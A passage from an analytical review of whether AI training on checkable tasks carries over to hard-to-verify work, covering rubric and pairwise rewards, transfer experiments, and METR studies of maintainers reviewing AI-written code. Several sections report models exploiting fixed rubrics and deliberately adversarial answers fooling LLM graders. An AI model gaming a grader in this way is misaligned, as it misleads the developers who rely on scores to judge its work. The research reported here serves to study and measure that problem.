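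Developers can also check for problems without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without it. These probabilities rise as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every main run, they peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use them to decide roughly when to stop training. But they measure how well the model has learned the rubric, so they wouldn't reflect anything the rubric leaves out.

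### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Absolute scores stop being useful once most answers meet most criteria. If all 16 answers earn 1.00, the model learns nothing. Comparing the answers with each other avoids this, because a judge can often pick the better of two good answers.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built a version of this at Alibaba. The judge first lists the differences between two answers, then writes criteria for that pair and says which answer is better on each, and by how much. A program combines the verdicts. In principle this also helps with gaps in the rubric, since the judge can add a criterion when it sees an error or padding in one of the answers. To save computing power, the system compares each answer with one randomly chosen answer from the group instead of all of them. Simple automatic checks cover requirements such as word limits.

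Jia and colleagues changed only the reward, keeping the model and training questions the same. With a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single learned score, the average over five benchmarks was 68.4. Scoring answers one at a time against written principles gave 69.4, and comparing them in pairs under the same principles gave 71.3. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from the conventional reward model to pairwise comparison came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model grades creative writing, which rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point.

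The JudgeMark result is relevant to the gap Greenblatt thinks is larger, between work a model can check as it goes and work it can't. A model that gets better at telling good writing from bad has narrowed that gap slightly. But the result comes from one benchmark and one training run on an in-house model, and grading other people's stories is a different skill from noticing that one's own plan is failing.

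### Adding criteria as training goes on

Another problem is that a model can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues at Oxford and Microsoft trained models on one criterion at a time, such as the coherence of a story's plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

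Their solution is to add a new criterion every 100 steps, before the decline sets in. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria the newest counts for 0.5 and each of the others for 0.125. Grading is pairwise. If the model writes *G* answers to a prompt, the reward for an answer on one criterion is

*R* = (number of other answers it beats) / (*G* − 1).

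In a group of eight answers, one that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or about 0.71. The method needs many comparisons for each prompt, 28 per criterion or 364 across 13 criteria.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so no stronger model supervises the training. This can work only if the model can recognise when a story is better than those it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues first tested this by having a model choose the best of several of its own stories. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single unselected ones, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and with the size of the model.

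Two parts of the method, pairwise grading and the growing rubric, mattered in different fields. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, another small model. The fiction column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's.

| Training method | Fiction win rate | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise grading | 69.6% | not given |
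| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise grading | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Pairwise grading produced almost all the benefit in fiction, while the growing rubric produced most of it in medicine. Motwani and colleagues think this is because medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to verify, so absolute scores already work well. If they are right, pairwise grading will matter most for the contested kinds of work that are furthest from RLVR.

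Three professional human annotators backed up the fiction result. Each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order, and they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that the gains don't only reflect the preferences of AI graders. It does not show that the growing rubric beats a fixed one, because the annotators compared the trained model only with the model before training.

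Training raised the small model's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a model of the same family and twice the size, from 12.1% to 40.0%. This made up for much of the difference in size, but not all of it. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas the researchers saw earlier methods level off within a few hundred. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps of training on checkable answers. Steps differ in size between projects, so the comparison is rough, but developers still seem able to make good use of much more computing power when answers are checkable. Motwani and colleagues write that the gap between open-ended and checkable domains has widened as reinforcement learning has scaled up.

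### Rewriting the question along with the rubric

Some questions are too broad for any rubric to work well. A good answer to "explain machine learning" could take so many forms that the criteria become vague. Zhang and colleagues found that simply asking a model to narrow the question can make matters worse, because the model tends to add a guideline or document that nobody can check. Every answer then fails, so the training gets no signal.

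In one example, a user asked what level of testosterone is safe for men. The naive rewrite was a question about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and none of its six criteria separated good answers from bad. QUBRIC extracts the main points from several stronger models' answers and builds a scenario around one or two of those points. In its version, a sports doctor sees a high testosterone reading in a powerlifter's annual check-up and must decide what it means. Ten of the 13 criteria for this question separated good answers from bad. QUBRIC writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the trainee's, so they target what the trainee gets wrong. It keeps only questions that the trainee passes 20% to 50% of the time.

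The Amazon team trained Qwen2.5-32B this way and tested it on Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares answers to difficult prompts. The score rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Rubric training on the original questions, without the rewriting, lowered the score from 71.0 to 68.6. On another benchmark, the score for strictly following format instructions fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

QUBRIC makes open-ended questions trainable partly by making them less open-ended. Stronger models rewrite each question to have a definite core answer, so the model being trained doesn't have to work out what matters. It still improved on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that did not resemble the training data, with the average score rising from 56.4 to 62.7. Within the legal test, it gained 12.6 points on open-ended writing and only 3.2 on case analysis that depends on knowledge. These are single runs,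 and AI judges graded two of the three tests, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would see if the training had helped only with neatly framed questions.

### Leaving the checkable parts to a program

Many open-ended tasks contain parts that a program can check. Assessing a whole chart description may take judgment, but the figures in it are either right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, scores these parts separately in answers to questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. An LLM judge handles the remaining criteria. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

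The automatic checks make the grader slightly harder to fool. When Yu and colleagues wrote answers designed to trick it, it gave undeserved credit on 21.2% of the criteria without the checks and 18.0% with them. Across 15 benchmarks, training with the mixed rubric beat plain RLVR by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. Most of those benchmarks have checkable answers, so the result is better evidence that training can get more out of partly checkable work than that it can improve judgment.

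### What companies have said, and how much it proves

The companies with the most capable models reveal little about how they train them, so outsiders often have to rely on short public remarks. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that multi-page proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them meant going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards.

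The grading was good evidence that the model could write proofs, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI could train open-ended skills in general. Proofs take experts time to check, but experts who check the same proof nearly always agree on whether it is correct. They often disagree about research plans or business strategies. Wei also didn't say in the announcement what had replaced the verifiable reward.

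Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that handles the final stages of training, later made a broader statement. In an interview after the release of GPT-5.5, published in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (2026), he said that OpenAI had applied the algorithms it developed for verifiable rewards to the "messy real world" and begun to optimise for usefulness to users. He named this as one of three reasons progress had felt so fast.

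Dubois is in a position to know, and his account fits the published research. But his main example is practical programming, much of which is still testable. Two of the three benchmarks he describes as more realistic than programming contests, GAIA and SWE-bench Pro, are also graded automatically. "Messy" work in this sense may have unclear instructions and many steps but still produce results that a program can check. Training models on such work would be a real extension of RLVR, but it would not show that OpenAI can train judgment where no check exists.

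Published experiments give outsiders more to weigh. The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A statement without measurements | Dubois on GPT-5.5 | The size of the gain and the kind of work are unclear |
| A score on the developer's own test | Zhang and colleagues on a shopping assistant | The test may reward the same habits as the training |
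| A score from a separate grader on unfamiliar tasks | Zhang and colleagues on legal, moral and narrative reasoning | AI graders may share blind spots |
| Blind preference by people on familiar tasks | Motwani and colleagues on short fiction | The skill may not carry over to other work |
| Blind preference by outside experts on unfamiliar tasks | None of the studies above | Experts may still disagree |

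The shopping example shows why a company's own test deserves caution. On 200 conversations with Amazon's assistant, switching from automatic rewards to rubrics written for each question raised the share of replies rated good from 38.7% to 65.0%. That gain is far larger than any of Zhang and colleagues' gains on public benchmarks, and the company chose the conversations, the rating guidelines and the grader. The gain may be real, since the training was for exactly this work, but it is a poor guide to how the method would perform elsewhere.

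The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable. Unfamiliar tasks guard against narrow training, and human readers help catch a model that has merely learned what AI graders rate highly. The second danger looks more serious after Mahmoud and colleagues' results, in which even strong graders that shared a rubric approved of answers they otherwise rated worse.

A developer could produce the top kind of evidence fairly easily, for example by training a model with rubrics on medicine and science, then asking lawyers or engineers to compare its advice with the starting model's without telling them which is which. Evidence about buffer time would also require longer tasks. Directing research takes a series of decisions, each of which limits the next, and it is hard to tell from a single final score which decision was wrong. Motwani and colleagues propose training on such work in stages, grading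 first the choice of sources, then the synthesis and finally the report, but they leave the experiment for future work.

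## Does training on mathematics and code improve judgment elsewhere?

Transfer occurs when training on one kind of work improves performance on another. Toner's second question, about spillover, is whether this happens between verifiable and hard-to-verify skills. If training on mathematics and code also taught a model to give good advice or pick promising research directions, the lag would shrink without anyone learning to grade such work. In published experiments, mathematics training carries over well to many other tasks with right answers and partly to everyday conversation. Nobody has shown that it improves expert-level judgment.

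### How to test for transfer

In the cleanest experiment, researchers take two identical copies of a model, train one only on tasks that a program can check, and leave the other unchanged. Both copies then do the same open-ended work, such as planning a clinical trial or advising on a contract dispute. Experts choose the better result without knowing which copy produced it.

The results of such tests depend heavily on the starting model. A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and often doesn't answer the question. Almost any further training partly fixes this, so a base model can improve at open-ended work just by learning to answer. Starting from a model that already works as an assistant avoids this problem. Training another copy on open-ended prompts also helps, because it shows how much improvement was possible.

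### Mathematics to other tasks with right answers

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model, on 47,000 mathematics examples. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of four tests.

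| Tests | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as code and medicine | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(The 51.0% is the average of the four published scores. The paper prints 60.0%, apparently by mistake.)

To compare models, Huan and colleagues calculate a transferability index:

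index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored +29 on tasks needing little reasoning, meaning that its relative gain on them was 29% of its relative gain in mathematics. But nearly nine-tenths of that figure comes from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a large relative gain because the starting score was low. Accuracy at following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Every test in the study also has right answers, so the study provides little evidence about judgment.

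*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes broad transfer at a much larger scale. Training on about 120,000 coding environments also raised the model's scores on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), however, reports that reinforcement learning on only code and search did not improve scores on general tests of tool use, whereas training on thousands of varied synthetic tasks did. One of these tasks was planning a trip under a list of budget rules, which is hard to do but easy for a program to check. DeepSeek therefore got the improvement by widening the range of checkable tasks, without needing a way to grade judgment. Since training on code and search can fail to improve even other tool use, we shouldn't assume that it improves strategy.

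### Mathematics to open-ended conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closest to the ideal experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of passes, and varied only which prompts and which reward they used. The reward came from either a verifier, which checks only the final answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on everyday requests (AlpacaEval) and on harder prompts (Arena-Hard).

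| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

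Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Much of this gain probably came from the base model learning to answer properly rather than from better judgment. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two benchmarks. If checkable questions taught judgment, that much more training should have led to higher scores.

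Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. Chat training, which used no reference answers, raised the MATH500 score almost as much as mathematics training did. *MARO* (2026) also found that training models through social interaction improved their mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, offers a partial explanation: training on human preferences makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a length limit. A small amount of almost any reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has.

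Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model twice the size. A second AI judge gave lower scores but still put chat training well ahead of mathematics training, by 21.9% to 8.9% on AlpacaEval. However, no people rated the answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text, and an AI judge may not notice that the text is poor.

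*DeepSeek-R1* helps with the base-model problem because it gives scores after each stage of training. The model could already hold a conversation when large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning began.

| Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a small set of conversational reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
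| Imitation of reasoning and general text | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

When DeepSeek trained R1, reinforcement learning on reasoning added 15 points in mathematics and under 6 on AlpacaEval, but lowered the Arena-Hard score by almost 4. The big gains in conversation came in the last stage of training, when DeepSeek began rewarding the answers people prefer. Those gains may be partly an artefact, because DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward from comparisons in Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1 is also nearly two years old, and developers have since done far more training on checkable tasks.

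### When the training does harm

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate mathematics solutions made it much worse at other tasks. Its accuracy at following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. When asked for a resignation email, its word choices differed from the base model's in 158 places, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the additions were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of working through a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade* explains that earlier behaviour keeps appearing in those attempts and persists as long as it still earns rewards.

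Reinforcement learning can still do some harm. When Yin and colleagues gave their chat-trained model another round of training, on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its Arena-Hard score rose by a point.

The evidence on social judgment is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on one test and worse in every pairing on another. On the third, which involves beliefs about beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

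Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts social reasoning, but some of the "collapsed" reasoning may just have been cut off before the model answered. They limited outputs to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on the nested-belief test cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the same length.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model families at successive stages of training by having copies of each model play cooperation games with each other. Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after later preference or reward training. As in Huan and colleagues' study, most of the change had already appeared by the end of imitation training. But only one of the seven families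 specialises in mathematics, so this is evidence about post-training in general. Cooperating less is also not always bad judgment, though it reduced the players' average earnings in two of the games.

### Habits and taste

Mathematics training teaches the general habits that Toner described, such as noticing a mistake and trying again. R1-Zero also began to explore alternative solutions as training went on. Persistence is a similar habit, but taste is different because it means knowing which of several options is good.

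How much a model gains from checking its work depends on the standard it checks against. In algebra, it can substitute its answer back into the equation. When it rereads a business plan, it can rely only on its own taste, and if that taste is poor, it may replace a good idea with a bad one. Better checking habits should therefore help most where the model's taste is already decent.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, show that habits of reasoning can help with open-ended requests if training rewards them on such requests. They trained pairs of models on everyday prompts with the same reward model, and let only one of each pair reason before answering. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the average on three chat tests from 35.8 to 44.0, but the creative writing score only from 83.6 to 84.3. Human raters also preferred the reasoning version of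 a closely related model. During training, the model learned to list the user's constraints, group its ideas and revise earlier parts of its plan as it reasoned, none of which a mathematics verifier specifically rewards.

Even if training on mathematics doesn't directly improve a model's judgment, it might help the model learn judgment faster, so that small, hand-picked sets of examples would be enough, as Toner guessed. This weaker kind of transfer would still matter, but there is little sign of it so far. After Yin and colleagues' chat training, the base model scored 61.2% on AlpacaEval and the mathematics-trained model only 48.8%, with almost no difference on Arena-Hard. Bhaskar and colleagues' training raised the average chat and writing score of OpenThinker2-7B, a strong mathematics model, from 37.4 to 40.5, while an ordinary assistant model from a similar base reached 48.3.

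### How far the optimists and Greenblatt disagree

Many machine-learning researchers expect large-scale training on checkable tasks to have broad benefits. Toner quotes researcher Nathan Lambert's 2025 forecast that reasoning models would reach better peak performance in many unexpected fields, including some without verifiable answers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* similarly suggests that training agents on code develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

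Greenblatt, who sees little transfer of taste between fields, ran a trial in which agents showed good habits without much taste. He asked them to improve an AI system that was already well optimised, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. They kept working, but spent most of the time on small tweaks and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

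These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists' best evidence is about solving problems with right answers, where better habits are enough to raise the score, while Greenblatt's is about choosing what to do. Frontier agents also score near chance on research proposals, which fits his view. He finds that poor taste limits even the quality of AI-written code, although developers train models heavily on code. Tests reward a program for working but rarely for being easy to maintain, so a model can practise programming for a long time without learning what good programmers value.

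The main disagreement is about scale. An optimist can fairly object that results from 5,000 prompts and a four-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about training runs thousands of times larger. Greenblatt considers larger models, but his evidence is his own impressions of them. As Toner notes, researchers have no theory that predicts how much training on one task will improve another, so only experiments at scale can settle the disagreement.

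### Why comparing released models can't settle it

Comparing a company's new reasoning model with its previous model is a poor test of transfer, because the two usually differ in their pretraining, data and human feedback as well. R1's stages show how misleading the comparison can be. Between the first and last rows of the table above, its AlpacaEval score rose by 37.5 points while its mathematics also improved. The reasoning training contributed 5.7 points, but someone who saw only those two rows might credit it with the whole increase.

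Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. MiMo-V2-Flash beats Kimi K2 Thinking by 10.6 points on a multilingual coding test. On Arena-Hard, it trails by 17.8 points on difficult prompts but leads by 6.1 points on creative writing. Readers could use these figures to argue for or against transfer, depending on which test they chose.

The choice of baseline is a similar problem. Bhaskar and colleagues report that mathematics-trained models do badly at chat and creative writing. These models scored lower than the ones the team trained for those tasks, but three of the four scored higher on creative writing than the standard assistant model from the same family. Several had learned by imitating other models' reasoning, so this advantage may not come from mathematics either.

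Gong and colleagues compared Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, which removes most of these differences. But this comparison measures the effect of thinking longer about a question. Both modes use the same weights, so both would have any taste the model gained from mathematics training.

### The result to look for

Blind comparisons would give strong evidence of transfer if experts preferred a model's work after large-scale training on only checkable tasks to its work before. The model should already be a competent assistant beforehand, and the work should be far from mathematics and code, such as policy advice or plans for biology experiments. The answers should be similar in length so that padding can't explain the preference. If experts preferred the trained version in 60% of 300 independent comparisons, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would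 be stronger if the preference kept growing with more training, unlike Yin and colleagues' results, which plateaued.

A second test could separate taste from habits. Researchers would show both copies pairs of finished proposals and ask which one experts preferred. Persistence would help little with that choice, so a gain would suggest better taste.

No developer appears to have published either result. The experiment would not be expensive for a company that already trains in stages. DeepSeek had the two versions of R1 it needed, one from just before the reinforcement learning on reasoning and one from just after, but published only automated scores for them.

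## Is AI-written software improving as fast for human reviewers as for automatic tests?

Software allows an unusually clean comparison because automatic tests and human reviewers can grade the same code. Tests show whether the code does what it should, while reviewers also consider whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change later. In the largest study that used both kinds of grading, reviewers accepted far fewer AI-written changes than passed the tests. Both rates were rising, but it is unclear from the data whether the reviewers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly.

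### Messier tasks, still graded by a program

An early attempt at the question came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. From the results they estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the fitted chance of success is

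*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A program scored every task, so the researchers checked whether the trend held for work more like real jobs. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a resource that can run out, mistakes that can't be undone, and no way to check an answer along the way. They gave each task that takes a person about a minute or more one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By the same count, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

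Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. But agents improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves.

One criticism of METR's analysis is that even the messiest tasks were tidy. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that no model in METR's chart succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, which explains part of that low figure. A bigger problem for judging progress on human-reviewed work is that the tasks were scored automatically. A task can earn messiness points for a scarce resource or a changing environment and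 still have an answer that takes a second to check. METR's analysis is decent evidence that progress extends to modestly messy tasks, but weak evidence about work that only a person can judge.

Making a task messier can slow people down without making it harder for AI. When Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file names in a document-search task and made the question vaguer, people took 53 minutes instead of 24. But the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the original wording had led it to search for a name that wasn't there.

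### What human reviewers found

In August 2025 METR graded AI-written code by hand as well as with automatic tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the developers had needed for the whole task.

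Results from one model can't show a trend. But METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested that agents might be improving at these as fast as at writing working code, though from a lower starting point.

In March 2026, METR published a study that could test this. It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed changes, for 95 issues in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

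1. Each model made one attempt at each issue, and the benchmark's tests graded it.
2. The maintainers reviewed the attempts that passed, without knowing who or what had written them. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejected.
3. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. They approved only 68% of these.
4. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose work maintainers approved 34% of the time therefore scored 50%.

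The human baseline matters because reviewers disagree. Without it, a model that wrote code as well as the projects' human contributors would seem to fail a third of the time.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply average scores of roughly 58% on the tests and 33% from the maintainers. They also imply that test scores were rising by about 28 points a year and maintainers' scores by about 18. METR puts the difference between these rates at 9.6 points a year.

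The maintainers' reasons for rejecting work show some progress that the approval rate misses, because a yes-or-no merge decision, like the pass marks in the debate experiment, doesn't count partial improvement. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least about 80% of the way to being mergeable, but the gap and the difference in trend stayed about the same.

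### A firm gap and a shaky trend

The table gives METR's main result and several variations. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. A positive number in the last column means maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores.

| Comparison | Tests minus maintainers (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
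| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| No adjustment for the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in level is well supported, since it is about nine times its standard error and appears in all three projects. The weakest part of the calculation is probably the 68% approval rate for human work, which rests on only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 54%, but the gap would still be about 16 points.

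Faulty tests could also distort the comparison, since METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything the tests rejected. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that fail correct solutions. METR tested its assumption by showing maintainers 31 attempts, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found an acceptable attempt for only one of the issues. Correcting for errors at that rate barely changed the results.

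The trend is much less certain. Maintainers' scores rose an estimated 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so the gap could plausibly be anything from zero to about 20 points a year. Much of the apparent slowdown comes from GPT-5, which came out late in the period and wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models by the maintainers' standards. Leaving out only GPT-5 restricts the comparison to models that led the field when they came out, and the plausible range then runs from maintainers' scores gaining on test scores by 20 points a year to falling behind by 28. On scikit-learn, maintainers' scores are estimated to have risen faster than test scores.

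The unadjusted trend of 15.5 points is partly an artefact of the different scales, though it looks more solid. If maintainers approve only 68% of good human work, a model improving towards the human standard can gain up to 68 points on their scale and up to 100 on the tests.

The comparison also depends on the measure. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than automatic test scores in points or in odds, but slightly faster in proportion to their average level, by about 55% a year against 49%. I would not put much weight on either conclusion, because the data cover only five models released over 15 months.

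The agents also had no chance to revise. A human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, and the 47 human changes had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. (The review was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.) The gap is easy to close if one comment such as "follow the project's naming rules" is enough to fix most rejected changes, but if a maintainer has to explain each flaw, a person is still supplying the judgment. Counting the rounds of review and the minutes of a maintainer's time that each change needs would show which is closer to the truth.

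### Why time horizons are a poor measure of this gap

METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

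METR trusts the finding that tests give much longer horizons than maintainers do, but not the apparent growth of that gap from a factor of two to a factor of six. The conversion to horizons magnifies small differences when success depends only weakly on task length. In the formula above, halving the odds of success at every length halves the horizon if *β* is 1, but divides it by four if *β* is 0.5. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so *β* is hard to estimate, and some of these horizons lie well away from most of the data. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

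METR's main time-horizon series has other limits as a guide to hard-to-verify work. All its tasks are scored automatically, and companies can train models on anything a program can score. In METR's list of the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors writes that this bias is hard to avoid because doing so would mean building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies have. The author adds that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and that price didn't predict whether models succeeded on one set of freelance software jobs.

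The human times come from people new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. One issue, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. In about 30 runs, the models tested earned only a little partial credit on this issue and never completed it. A model with a one-hour time horizon may therefore be unable to do a task that takes an experienced maintainer a few minutes.

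The time-horizon series is also nearing the limit of what it can reliably measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Easily checked projects have pulled away

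Greenblatt of Redwood Research nevertheless uses time horizons to compare three kinds of software work, and his estimates suggest that the gap is growing mainly between easily checked tasks and the rest. In March 2026, he estimated that the 50% horizon on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of 4, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible. He thinks that horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work are 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this shortfall isn't growing quickly.

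Together, these estimates put the horizon on easily checked projects at 40 to 60 times the horizon on ordinary company work. The factors are easier to interpret as delays. Greenblatt reckons that horizons on METR's suite doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that pace:

- a factor of 2 or 3 is 1 to 1.6 doublings, or about 4 to 6 months;
- a factor of 4 is two doublings, or 7 months;
- a factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months.

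AI progress on ordinary company work would then be roughly half a year behind progress on METR's suite, with the gap holding steady. Progress on METR's suite is more than a year behind progress on the easily checked projects. Most of the surprise has come from those projects, where agents can test and fix their own work.

If an agent completes months of easily checked programming, that is weak evidence that it can handle a month of ordinary work. But a widening gap between performance on the two kinds of work is not evidence that progress on ordinary work has stalled, because the gap can widen while both improve quickly. Forecasts of ordinary work should allow for a longer lag when they start from the most spectacular software projects than when they start from METR's suite.

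Greenblatt's factors are impressions, and many company tasks also have tests, so they don't measure judgment alone. If taste improves as slowly as he thinks, the shortfall on company work should be growing, but he doesn't see it growing fast. Perhaps much of that work needs little taste, or agents make up for poor taste with extra effort, as his own agents did. His view of company work fits the maintainer study, which found a large gap and no reliable sign that it was closing or widening.

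### Models from 2026

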